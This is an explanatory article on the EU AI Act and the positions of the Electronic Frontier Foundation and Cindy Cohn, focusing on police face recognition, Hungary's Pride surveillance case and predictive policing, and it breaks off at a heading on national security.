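# Cindy Cohn and the Electronic Frontier Foundation on the EU AI Act

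## The AI Act, EFF and who speaks for it

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies directly to companies and public bodies in every member state, as well as to firms elsewhere that sell AI systems in the EU. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a digital civil-liberties group in San Francisco that also lobbies on European technology law. The lawyer Cindy Cohn led it from 2015 to June 2026. EFF has published little about the Act, while its European allies have published a great deal, so readers can easily credit EFF or Cohn with positions that other people wrote.

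### How the Act works

The Act is fundamentally a product-safety law. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies and campaigns on automated decisions, told Democracy Technologies that the Act treats AI as a product and leads to the same CE marking that car seats and hair dryers carry. Most duties therefore fall on the "provider", the company that puts a system on the market, and fewer on the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. A police force that buys face-recognition software is usually a deployer. Civil-liberties lawyers usually ask what the state may do to a person, which a law built around products addresses only in places.

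The AI Act imposes stricter duties on uses of AI that could do more harm, and bans those at the top of the scale. Some bans are complete, such as the one on building face databases by scraping pictures from the internet. Others have exceptions, including, according to AlgorithmWatch, the bans on live face recognition by police and on some predictive policing (forecasting who will commit a crime).

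The next category is high-risk systems, which a company may sell if it manages their risks, documents how they work, keeps records and lets a human oversee them. An annex to the Act lists the areas covered, including hiring, education, policing and border control. During the negotiations, lawmakers added a filter that lets a provider conclude that its own system is not high-risk even if it is used in a listed area. A coalition analysis, AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), blames heavy lobbying by industry for that change.

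Lighter transparency duties apply to systems such as chatbots, whose makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, and to deepfakes, which must be labelled. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many tasks and which other firms build into their products. Makers of the most capable models have extra safety duties because of what the Act calls "systemic risk". The Act imposes almost no duties on most other software, such as spam filters, and does not cover anything a government uses solely for national security. A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

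### From proposal to law

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. That first draft already contained a ban on some forms of face recognition in public, according to *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024) by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups that includes EFF. The Council, where national governments sit, and the elected European Parliament then had to agree on the draft.

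Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* reported that members backed a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance. In a reaction carried by EUbusiness, EDRi called the result "in many ways a win for fundamental rights". This was the high point for the campaigners, but Parliament's position was only a starting point for negotiations with the governments.

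Those talks ended in December 2023 with a deal that took 37 hours of bargaining in its last week. The next day, Truthout's *EU's AI Act Falls Short* quoted privacy advocates who expected the text to fail on live face recognition. Parliament approved the deal in March 2024 and the Council in May. By then EDRi was describing the final Act as "disappointingly full of holes" on biometric surveillance. The date of a campaign document therefore matters, because campaigners were still arguing about what the law should contain in the summer of 2023, and by 2024 they were writing about how to live with the law that passed.

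The Act's duties start in stages:

- The bans have applied since 2 February 2025.
- The duties on general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU AI Act* timeline records that the Commission had unveiled a voluntary code of practice for them the month before.
- The high-risk rules were due in August 2026 and August 2027, until a 2026 amending law, the AI omnibus, postponed them.
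- AI systems inside the EU's large migration databases have until 2030 to comply.

### EFF, its European staff and its leaders

Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, started EFF in July 1990 with the programmer John Gilmore and the Grateful Dead lyricist John Perry Barlow. EFF brings lawsuits, mostly in American courts, and also analyses policy, runs campaigns and writes privacy software. Cohn described it as a 125-person organisation when EFF announced that she would step down.

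EFF's European work depends on a few people. Its *A Fundamental-Rights Centered EU Digital Policy* (2024) lists two contacts, with their titles at the time: Christoph Schmon, International Policy Director, and Svea Windwehr, Assistant Director of EU Policy. It also includes EFF's number in the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that lobby the EU institutions. Windwehr's biography, published with one of her articles, lists artificial intelligence and surveillance among her subjects. Before joining EFF, she ran the Center for User Rights at the Society for Civil Rights, a Berlin litigation group, and earlier worked at Google and in the European Commission department responsible for digital policy.

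Cohn made her career in the American courts. She first worked with EFF in 1993, as outside lead attorney for Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics who wanted to publish encryption code that US export rules classed as a munition. She argued that publishing code is speech, and won. She was legal director and general counsel from 2000 to 2015 and then executive director, according to EFF's *Nicole Ozer Named Electronic Frontier Foundation's Executive Director*. MIT Press published her memoir, *Privacy's Defender*, in March 2026. Her last day at EFF was 16 June 2026, when she published her farewell post, *Onward, Friends* (Cohn, 2026).

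Nicole Ozer has led EFF since 1 June 2026. She came from a research centre at UC Law San Francisco, after two decades running the technology programme of the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California. She knows police surveillance well. EFF (2026) credits her with a model law for local democratic control of surveillance systems that inspired 25 laws across the United States, and with campaigns on the face-recognition policies of large technology companies. In her first weeks, Ozer (2026) contrasted a future of openness and fundamental rights with one of "fear, surveillance, and centralized power" in *Building Our Future Together*. That is a statement of outlook, and EFF's main text on the AI Act predates her arrival.

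### What Cohn has said about AI

Cohn appears to have made no public statement about the AI Act. Her remarks on AI are brief and mostly concern what governments can do with data they already hold.

The fullest of these statements by Cohn comes from a March 2026 podcast interview, *Cindy Cohn on How to Sustain the Fight Against Authoritarianism* (Hendrix, 2026). She described "contact chaining", in which an intelligence agency starts from one suspect and follows records of who communicated with whom. After the attacks of September 2001, she said, the US government followed these chains for three steps, so everybody who had phoned the same pizza parlour as a terrorist could be put on a watch list. She said AI lets governments do even more with the same records. She also called privacy "a check on power" and borrowed Edward Snowden's phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" for surveillance systems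 that one government builds and a worse one inherits.

Cohn made that argument about the National Security Agency and the Trump administration, and her remedies were encryption, privacy law and litigation. She did not apply the argument to European police databases, though a reader easily could.

Her general attitude to regulation is less clear. The programme notes for Plutopia News Network's *Cindy Cohn* paraphrase her as saying that blunt internet regulation cannot simply solve social problems, and that groups like EFF help to "stress test" proposed solutions. In August 2025 she co-hosted an episode of EFF's podcast *How to Fix the Internet* with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of AI hype, and praised him for a clear-eyed view of the technology's risks and benefits. This suggests some distance from both alarm and enthusiasm about AI, but praising a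 guest is weak evidence of her position on legislation.

After leaving EFF, Cohn gave another long interview, published as Thomson's *Exclusive interview with Cindy Cohn*. In it, she described "an epidemic of police misusing their surveillance power" in the United States and argued that having more technology companies would make it harder for government to strong-arm them. She made the remark about police while arguing against giving them a way around encryption, so quoting it as her verdict on the AI Act's exceptions for police would be a mistake.

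### EFF's main statement on the Act

Any position EFF has on the Act is institutional, and the main source is the 2024 policy paper that names Schmon and Windwehr. The ten-page paper contains recommendations to the EU for its 2024–2029 term and deals mostly with online platforms, competition, privacy and encryption.

The AI Act comes up twice. It first appears in a list of four laws that EFF says the EU and its member states should enforce in a "rights-respecting" way. The others are the Digital Services Act, on how platforms handle content, the Digital Markets Act, on the conduct of the largest platforms, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The second mention is one bullet point in the last chapter, on surveillance. EFF warns that "law enforcement exceptions risk undermining key safeguards", citing face recognition and predictive policing, and asks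 for enforcement that protects people against discrimination and surveillance. In the next bullet, EFF urges member states to use their power to ban biometric surveillance under national law.

The timing partly explains this brevity. EFF wrote after the text was final and before any of the bans applied, so it had no draft to amend and no enforcement record to judge. The paper cites no article of the Act and proposes no new wording. It is therefore good evidence of what worried EFF about the finished law, but not of what EFF wanted during the three years of negotiation.

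EFF asks that any algorithmic decision affecting a person's rights come with safeguards for transparency, explainability and fairness. It then goes further, adding that machine learning "is generally not fit for such decisions". The Act's high-risk tier, by contrast, permits many such decisions under conditions. EFF does not say whether it would rather forbid them. Based on these two statements, it could want either strict conditions that most systems would fail or a presumption against using machine learning for these decisions at all.

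In the document, EFF does not mention the Act's rules for general-purpose models or its exemptions for open-source software. The chapter on competition includes EFF's calls for the EU to challenge an "emerging generative AI oligopoly" and, separately, to strengthen open-source projects, but EFF ties neither request to the AI Act.

At the end of 2024, EFF (2024) published a review of the year in European tech regulation. It covers Meta's paid tier for users who refuse tracking, Apple's terms for rival app stores, a commissioner's letter to Twitter about political content, and the new European Media Freedom Act. It never mentions the AI Act, which had entered into force that August. The review was one article in a series, so the omission does not prove indifference, but it is consistent with the policy paper, which has a chapter on platform law and only a bullet point on the AI Act.

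### Who signed the coalition statements

The signatures do not support treating EDRi's demands on the AI Act as EFF's, although EFF calls itself an "active member" of the network and EDRi campaigned on the Act from the start.

In September 2023, while Parliament and the governments were still negotiating the Act, a coalition issued a statement, which Amnesty International published as *EU policymakers*. It called for a ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces (matching people's faces or other bodily traits against a database from a distance) "by all actors, without exception". An annex went through the draft almost article by article. The statement has 115 signatories, including some individual academics. EDRi is listed first, and EFF is not on the list.

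A quick reader could mistake two names further down the list for EFF. Number 40 is Electronic Frontier Finland, and number 41 is Elektronisk Forpost Norge, which is Norwegian for roughly the same thing. Both are separate national organisations, and neither signs for the American foundation.

EDRi's signature probably did not stand for all its members, since two of them, Bits of Freedom in the Netherlands and epicenter.works in Austria, also signed under their own names. EFF could have done the same, but its absence is no sign that it disagreed, since groups leave letters unsigned for many reasons, including a shortage of staff.

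The coalition's April 2024 analysis, which criticised the high-risk filter, has no list of signatories. It names eleven contributors from EDRi, Amnesty International, Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and other groups, but none from EFF. AlgorithmWatch and its co-authors also thank "all the organisations in our coalition" without listing them, so the absence of EFF's name is weaker evidence here than in September 2023. Neither document shows whether EFF signed the coalition's November 2021 statement.

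## Should police be allowed to identify people by face in public?

EFF generally opposes letting police identify people by face in public. In *Resisting the Menace of Face Recognition* (2021), it called the technology "so destructive that government must not use it at all" and backed the bans that Boston, San Francisco and other American cities had adopted. The article is about the United States and does not mention the AI Act. But EFF's 2024 policy paper for the EU links to it from the page on biometric surveillance, so it is the best guide to the reasoning behind the paper's brief remarks on the subject.

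### The case for a full ban

A person can change a stolen password but not a face, and most people show their faces everywhere they go. EFF argues that people lose their anonymity once software can match street-camera pictures to names, because police can then easily find out where someone has been, who they were with, and what they were doing. In its 2024 handbook for campaigners, *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, EDRi objects to treating people as "walking barcodes". It argues that scanning a crowd treats everyone in it as guilty until proven innocent, and that police can never show this to be necessary and proportionate, as human-rights law requires.

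Anonymity matters especially at political gatherings. EFF lists federal agencies and police forces in Miami, New York, Pittsburgh and elsewhere that used face recognition to identify Black Lives Matter protesters. It argues that people who fear retaliation will stay away. Recital 32 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, also says that live identification can create "a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from assembling.

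The software also makes mistakes. EFF names three Black men, Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Robert Williams, whom American police wrongly arrested because of face recognition. EDRi reports that live systems on trial in London were right only about 19 per cent of the time. Even a low error rate produces many false alerts in a large crowd. If software wrongly flags one face in a thousand and 50,000 people walk past the camera, police get about 50 false alerts, whether or not the person they want is there.

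EFF notes that many studies have found face recognition makes more errors for people of colour than for white people. But it argues that even perfect software would discriminate, because cities put more cameras in minority neighbourhoods and police have often aimed surveillance at campaigners for racial justice. Better software weakens the objection about errors but makes the loss of anonymity worse, so the case for a permanent ban has to rest mainly on anonymity, protest and unequal policing.

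### The case for exceptions

The best argument for exceptions is that a complete ban could stop police from helping particular victims. Police could not use facial recognition to search a railway station's cameras for a kidnapped child, even if they had the child's photograph, knew the kidnapper had just taken the child there and could complete the search in seconds. The ban would also apply in the hour before an expected bombing, or while a murder suspect was on the run. In such cases the harm is grave, the search is for a specific person, and a judge can confine it to one place and a few hours. Recital 33, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, follows this reasoning in accepting live identification only in "exhaustively listed and narrowly defined situations" where an important public interest outweighs the risks.

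EFF's point about protest is a weak objection to a search of that kind. EDRi answers that the camera still scans every innocent passer-by to find one face. A city that installs the equipment for kidnappings will also have it ready for demonstrations. Much of the disagreement is about whether legal limits can hold once the cameras and software are in place.

Governments disagreed about this. According to EDRi, Germany and Austria were the most vocal about the dangers of live identification during the negotiations. Before the final vote, Austria filed a statement, quoted by EDRi, saying that the exceptions "are too far-reaching" and did not fit its understanding of proportionate interference with citizens' rights.

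### How the text changed

| | Commission proposal, 2021 | Parliament's position, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police in public | Ban with exceptions for victims, imminent threats and certain suspects | Ban without exceptions, for police and everyone else | Ban with exceptions for the same three purposes |
| Crimes that justify a search for a suspect | 32 offences, with a maximum sentence of at least three years | None | 16 categories of offence, with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
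| Approval of live use | Judge or independent authority; in emergencies, police could ask during or after use | None possible | Judge or independent authority; in emergencies, police must ask within 24 hours |
| Identification from recordings | Allowed as high-risk, with no approval for each case | Ban, except with a judge's approval in a serious criminal case | Allowed as high-risk, with approval in some cases |

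The final Act is much closer to the Commission's first draft than to Parliament's position, but it has a shorter list of crimes, a higher sentence threshold and a deadline for emergency requests.

### What Article 5(1)(h) allows

The ban covers police use of live identification in places open to the public. It does not stop an ordinary identity check, in which officers search a database because the person in front of them refuses to give a name or cannot. To scan a public place, police must meet these conditions:

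1. Their country must have a national law that permits live identification and specifies the purposes and offences it covers. Without such a law, the ban has no exceptions in that country.
2. They must strictly need the system for one of three purposes: to search for missing persons or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack; or to locate or identify a suspect in a listed crime.
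3. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, though in an emergency they may register it later.
4. A judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance and limit its duration, area and targets. In an emergency police may start at once, but they must request approval within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop and delete the data and results.
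5. They must notify the national regulators of each use, and may not take a decision that harms someone legally on the strength of the software's output alone.

The European Commission's *Annex II* lists the crimes, which include terrorism, murder, rape and kidnapping, but also drug trafficking, environmental crime and sabotage. National law must allow a sentence of four years or more for the crime, so a suspect who would probably receive a much shorter one can still qualify. EDRi's handbook wrongly describes the threshold as a minimum sentence of four years, which would be harder to meet.

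The emergency rule is also looser than it appears, because the 24-hour limit applies only to the request and the Act sets no deadline for the answer. Police could scan an entire one-day event before a judge ruled.

Another dispute concerns the word "confirm" in Article 5(2), which lets police use live identification only "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". EDRi, following the law professor Douwe Korff, argues that police must therefore already know whom they are looking for, which would rule out searches without a known target. This reading is reasonable but fits awkwardly with the third purpose, which includes the "identification" of a suspect. Scholars writing on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, call the exceptions vague and expect them to be difficult to apply.

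### The looser rule for recordings

Article 26(10) covers retrospective identification, in which police match faces in recorded footage. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police who search for a particular suspect or convicted person must request approval beforehand or within 48 hours. The paragraph does not list specific crimes, so any criminal offence qualifies. When negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* reported that such searches would concern people convicted or suspected of serious crimes, but the final paragraph does not include the word "serious".

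Police need no approval for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. This large exception appears to cover the familiar case in which police want to identify a thief filmed by a shop camera.

Some limits apply to every search. Police may not use the software in an untargeted way, without any link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person. They must record each use in the case file and report to regulators every year. They also may not make a harmful legal decision about someone based on a match alone.

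These rules do not bind police yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. EDRi claimed in its 2024 handbook that retrospective identification is in effect illegal until countries update their laws. Article 26(10) does not support that claim because, unlike Article 5, it does not require a national law. For now, the main EU limits come from the Law Enforcement Directive, which governs data protection in policing, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

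### Is the line between live and recorded use defensible?

Recital 32 justifies the stricter rule for live use on the grounds that its effects are immediate and there is little opportunity for checks. An officer who receives an alert may stop the wrong person within a minute, while a detective with a recording has time to compare photographs and look for other evidence. The distinction makes sense as protection against mistaken identity.

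Treating live and recorded face identification differently does much less to protect anonymity and protest. A protester who expects to be identified from a recording and fined by post a week later has almost as much reason to stay home as one who expects police to stop them on the street. Recordings also let police reconstruct months of past movements, which a live camera cannot do. EFF did not make this distinction in its 2021 position. Its proposed ban on government use would cover both matching an unknown suspect against police photographs and following an unidentified protester from camera to camera until they reach home.

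The Act's drafters saw that police might use the rules on recordings to get round the ban on live use. The European Commission's *Recital 95* page says the rules must not allow this, and that police should not use recordings for indiscriminate surveillance. The boundary between live and recorded use still depends on how long police wait, which they can control.

### Does a ban with exceptions restrict the practice or legalise it?

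EDRi mainly objects that the final Act could become a blueprint for the surveillance it was supposed to stop. In its handbook, EDRi calls the law a "potentially dystopian step towards legalising live public facial recognition" and says no EU country had ever explicitly allowed the practice.

Legally, that complaint goes too far, because the Act does not permit any police force to scan a street. Only a national law can do that, within the Act's limits, and EDRi itself tells campaigners that live face recognition without such a law is now always illegal. Before the Act, campaigners had to argue this under data-protection law, which contains no express ban. The political worry is more convincing. A minister who wants live face recognition can now copy a list of purposes that the EU has already accepted, and opponents can no longer argue that Europe rejects the practice altogether.

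EFF was more cautious than EDRi in its 2024 warning about police exceptions. It wrote that the biometric rules "leave many questions open", but it did not accuse the EU of legalising the practice. It called for national bans and asked EU agencies to refrain from biometric surveillance, particularly at borders. Articles 5(5) and 26(10) of the Act both allow member states to pass stricter laws, so a government could pass such a ban without any change to the Act.

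EDRi has drafted a clause that would prohibit "the use of remote biometric identification systems", live or retrospective, by anyone. If a parliament will not go that far, EDRi suggests permitting only one or two of the three purposes, raising the sentence threshold to six years, or removing crimes from the list. Campaigners could also try to block any bill that permits live use. Blocking a bill is easier than winning a ban, but a change of government could undo it more quickly.

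In 2024 EDRi saw the best prospects for a ban in Austria and Germany, where a parliamentary hearing had already explored the idea. It also cited the Italian data-protection authority's view that face recognition in public spaces can never be "targeted". If courts agreed, little of the exception for victims would remain. EDRi admits that campaigners may now have to fight over as many as 27 national laws instead of one European text.

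### Hungary's Pride marches

On 18 March 2025, Hungary's parliament amended three laws within 24 hours and without public debate, according to EDRi's *Legal analysis*. The amendments banned gatherings that break a rule in the country's child-protection law against "depicting or promoting homosexuality", which in effect banned Pride marches. Attending a banned gathering became a petty offence, with a fine of up to €500 according to eucrim's *Hungary*. The amendments also let police use face recognition for every petty offence, including jaywalking. Previously, they could use it only for petty offences punishable by detention.

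According to EDRi, police send a still image, probably taken from their own video of the march, over a direct connection to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences. The software converts the face into a mathematical description called a biometric template and compares it with templates made from identity cards, passports and driving licences. It returns codes for the five closest matches, and police decide which, if any, is the suspect. The standard procedure for other cases is slower and requires two experts to agree independently on a match.

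Which clause applies depends on when police make the identification. Article 5(1)(h) bans them from identifying marchers on the spot, and none of the exceptions fits. Attending a march is not on the list of crimes that can justify an exception, and even organising a banned march carries at most a year in prison. If police wait and run the pictures through facial recognition the next day, the use falls under Article 26(10), which did not yet apply in 2025.

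EDRi argues that the system counts as live. The Act's definition includes "limited short delays", so that police cannot avoid the ban by adding a brief delay. Under the Commission's guidelines, a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place. With a direct connection, police could get a name well before then, and the Hungarian law doesn't require them to wait. EDRi acknowledged that part of its argument rested on assumptions and filed a freedom-of-information request to check them. Article 5(1)(h) bans the use of live identification, so proof that police could name marchers on the spot is weaker than proof that they did.

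The ban also may not apply because it covers law enforcement, which the Act ties to criminal offences, and Hungary classes attending a march as a petty offence. EDRi replies that European courts consider the nature of an offence and its penalty as well as its national label, and that a punitive fine is enough to make it criminal. This is persuasive, but if attending a march counts as a crime, Hungarian police can more easily show the link to a crime that Article 26(10) requires for searches of recordings.

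A Commission spokesperson said that legality would depend on whether police used live or retrospective identification, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. heise online's *Pride parades* reported another statement, that the Commission would not hesitate to defend EU law. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped lead the negotiations on the Act, was firmer. He said that the Hungarian law appeared to allow a use "clearly falling under the AI Act's prohibitions", and told Euronews (2025) that Hungary would be "the first big test".

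In June 2025, two days before Budapest Pride, EFF announced that it had joined EDRi and nearly 50 other organisations in a letter asking the European Commission to open infringement proceedings, a form of legal action, against Hungary over Article 5 of the AI Act. They also asked for interim measures against Hungary's child-protection law. The letter applied the Act much more specifically than anything in EFF's policy paper. EFF stated as fact that the amendments authorised real-time face recognition, whereas EDRi had to argue this in its legal analysis from the length of the delay.

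Budapest Pride went ahead as a cultural event run by the city and drew record attendance. *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025), a guest article for EDRi by the European Center for Not-for-profit Law, describes the 4 October march in Pécs as the first to fall fully under the new rules. Police banned the march, Hungary's highest court upheld the ban, and people marched anyway. The Center accused the EU of signalling by its silence that governments could ignore fundamental rights. In November the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) and two other groups reported that organisers of some banned events were under criminal investigation.

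By early 2026, a year after the Act's bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The first change in Hungary came from voters, when Viktor Orbán, whose government had passed the amendments, lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar. On 13 October parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the child-protection law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). Those provisions had been the basis for banning Pride marches, according to NRK's *Ungarn opphever anti-LHBTQ-lover* (2026). Removing them does not by itself end the police power to use face recognition for every petty offence, because that power is in separate laws. It could still apply to other banned protests.

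## Predictive policing and the safeguards for other police AI

Predictive policing uses data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. EFF wants governments to ban it altogether. The AI Act bans only some forecasts about individuals and none about places. Much other police AI is subject to the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which will not apply until December 2027.

### EFF's feedback-loop argument

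EFF made its case in a September 2020 post called *Technology Can't Predict Crime, It Can Only Weaponize Proximity to Policing*. The post is about American police, but EFF's 2024 policy paper for the EU links to it from the words "predictive policing". EFF wrote it after Santa Cruz, California, became the first US city to ban the technology. The city had been an early user, starting in 2011 with software that divided parts of Santa Cruz into blocks 500 feet square and picked out those where crime was likely.

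The argument starts with police records, which contain only the crimes that people reported or officers noticed. Software that learns from these records sends officers to neighbourhoods with many recorded crimes. The officers find more offences there, partly because they are looking, and those offences go into the records used for the next forecast. Fewer officers visit other neighbourhoods, so more offences there go unrecorded. EFF quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who says that in effect "your model is controlling the next round of data you get". EFF argues that this does the most harm to people whom police already watch closely, such as people of colour, homeless people and immigrants.

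Forecasts about individuals can work the same way. After police in Pasco County, Florida, arrested a 15-year-old for stealing bicycles, officers in the sheriff's program went to his home 21 times in five months, and also to his gym and a parent's workplace. On a visit to another teenager, officers saw chickens in the backyard, and the teenager's mother was fined $2,500. Visits like these turn up minor offences that would go unnoticed in most families, and make further visits more likely.

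EFF's best evidence is a test in which the Human Rights Data Analysis Group ran a forecasting algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. The group found that the algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to low-income communities of colour. Public-health and census data gave a different picture of where drug users lived. This comparison is valuable because it checks the forecast against data that did not come from police records.

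EFF's argument is also easiest to make for drug crime, since police mostly discover it by looking for it. Burglary victims usually call the police whoever patrols the street, so the feedback loop should be weaker for burglary. It would not disappear, because some communities report crime more readily than others, as EFF points out.

### How accurate and how biased are the forecasts?

Supporters of crime maps argue that they are useful because crime clusters. In *Place-Based Predictive Policing*, the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson notes that police can identify patterns of higher risk for burglary and theft, and he lists budget cuts among the reasons American forces adopted predictive software. A force with few officers has good reason to send them where another break-in is most likely. In its *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European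 Commission also accepts that crime prediction can help authorities with scarce resources, but warns that it may reinforce bias and overlook a person's individual circumstances.

An early trial in Kent, England, gives some support to this case. For four months, the commercial program PredPol marked boxes on a map where it expected crime. According to an article in The Economist, excerpted by The Living Library, 8.5 per cent of all street crime happened inside the boxes, compared with 5 per cent for police analysts' predictions. The software did 70 per cent better than the analysts, although more than nine in ten street crimes still happened outside its boxes. This comparison matters because a force that gives up the software must still decide where to patrol. But the figures measure only where crime took place, and a good forecast can prevent crime only if the patrols that follow it are effective.

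The most direct evidence on bias comes from The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), which compared the neighbourhoods that PredPol's actual predictions targeted most and least. It found that PredPol was more likely to predict crime in areas with fewer White residents and in poorer areas. Ferguson told the reporters that nobody had done such an analysis before, although police had been paying for the technology for a decade.

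The Markup's finding shows which communities the software singled out, but it does not establish that the forecasts were wrong, because crimes that victims report may also be more common in poor areas. The Oakland test addresses that problem, but only for drug crime in one city. The underlying difficulty, as Upturn's *Predictive policing is happening now* points out, is that these systems predict which crimes police will detect.

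EFF's claim that technology "cannot predict crime" is therefore too strong for burglary maps, which can predict somewhat better than an analyst. Its warning about feedback is much more convincing for drug offences and other crimes that police find by searching. The Kent figures concern places, so they do not support scoring individuals.

### What Article 5(1)(d) bans

Article 5(1)(d) bans selling or using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the prediction relies "solely" on profiling the person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling, as in the GDPR, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person. Recital 42 gives nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of characteristics. The ban is based on the principle that authorities should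 judge people on their actual behaviour.

Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, as long as that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. In one of the Commission's examples, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they took part in dark-web chats about buying weapons. Investigators may then use software that combines crime maps with records of the suspects' number plates. *Automating Authority*, a 2025 report by the London civil-liberties research group Statewatch, explains that police can use such software on people they have already singled out, but not to single people out from a large dataset.

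Under the European Commission's guidelines, a police force cannot escape the ban by adding one trivial fact to a profile, because any additional element must be "real, substantial and meaningful". The Commission thinks the ban would probably cover a tool that rates a child's risk of future violence by the risk scores of siblings and friends. The guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, so courts may read the clause differently.

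The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the provision does not entirely prohibit crime forecasting. The ban covers only criminal offences, so an authority may still profile people to predict minor administrative offences. It also does not cover immigration, asylum or border control. According to Statewatch, a coalition called Protect Not Surveil tried and failed to extend the ban to those areas.

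### Three systems under Parliament's text and the final Act

Parliament's 2023 version did not contain the word "solely". As quoted in Fair Trials' *EU Parliament approves landmark AI law*, it banned risk assessments that predict offences from profiling, from personal characteristics "including the person's location", or from the past criminal behaviour of people or groups.

| System | Parliament's position, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
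|---|---|---|
| A score from personality traits alone | Banned | Banned |
| A score that includes past offences | Banned | Usually allowed as high-risk |
| A map of likely burglary locations | Probably banned | Allowed, probably without high-risk duties |

The score that includes past offences is the hardest to classify under the final text. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes tools that assess the risk of offending "not solely" from profiling, and the guidelines allow software that helps decide on a prisoner's early release using past offences and behaviour. But if police scored everyone with an old conviction, without any new suspicion, a lawyer could argue that the score was still based solely on profiling, because a criminal record is also personal data. The Commission's emphasis on verifiable facts suggests that it would allow many such tools, but a court might not.

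A map that scores streets for burglary risk falls outside the final ban because it doesn't assess individuals. It also doesn't fit the entry on the Act's high-risk list that covers a person's risk of offending. But if police use a street's score to rate someone who lives there, the European Commission treats the system as person-based, and the ban may apply.

The European Parliament clearly meant to go further. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary describes a ban on predictive policing "based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour". But the clause itself concerned risk assessments of "natural persons or groups thereof". A police force could have argued that a map made only from the addresses of past burglaries rates streets rather than people, so even Parliament's wording might not have covered the simplest maps.

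Fair Trials, a criminal-justice group, led the campaign for a full ban with EDRi and more than 50 other organisations. In Fair Trials' *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems*, its legal officer Griff Ferris called the result "a small victory". The group mainly objected that the ban omits geographic systems, which police across Europe use widely.

EFF's general position is also much broader than the final Act. EFF's standing page *Predictive Policing* advocates bans without exempting maps, and the Santa Cruz ordinance that EFF praised covers predictions about locations as well as people. EFF's 2024 warning about police exceptions does not address the more basic problem that police need no exception to use maps, because the Act's ban never covered maps.

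### Duties and secrecy for permitted systems

Makers of high-risk police AI must manage risks, document their systems and check the quality of their data. Police must assign oversight to people who have the training and authority to stop using the system and who understand automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Before first using a system, police must assess which groups it could harm and decide what they will do if that harm occurs. A maker cannot use the filter described earlier to declare a profiling tool harmless, because any listed system that profiles people counts as high-risk.

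The Act creates a public EU database of high-risk AI systems, but it puts systems for policing, migration and border control in a "secure non-public" section. According to Statewatch, only the Commission, the European Data Protection Supervisor and national supervisors can read that section. Makers of these systems do not have to enter the input data or operating logic, so even these bodies will not find that information there.

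Statewatch traces this secrecy to lobbying by the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers. In a document Statewatch obtained, the group took credit for changing the governments' position on publishing police AI systems. The argument for secrecy is that suspects could learn how to avoid detection. Statewatch accepts that police may need to keep details of particular investigations secret, but argues that the public should know what methods they have. That seems right for crime forecasts, because people whom police stop because of a score can't challenge it unless they know it exists, and knowing that a force uses forecasts does little to help a burglar.

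These rules only partly meet EFF's demand for transparency, explainability and fairness. The checks on data quality should help with fairness. For explainability, the Act gives people a right to learn what role a high-risk system played in a decision about them, but EU or national law can restrict that right. The rules do least for transparency because the register is closed.

EFF also holds the broader view that machine learning is generally unfit for decisions about people's rights. If that is right, better documentation would not make such uses acceptable. EFF does not argue for this view in its 2024 paper, and its argument in the 2020 post covers only policing. The obvious reply is that judges and officers have biases too, and that software can at least be tested. The Act largely follows this reasoning. In one of the Commission's permitted examples, a judge deciding whether to detain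 an accused person before trial consults a risk tool that uses income and employment status. EFF's objection has force here, because poverty could count against the accused even though a judge makes the final decision.

### National security and borders

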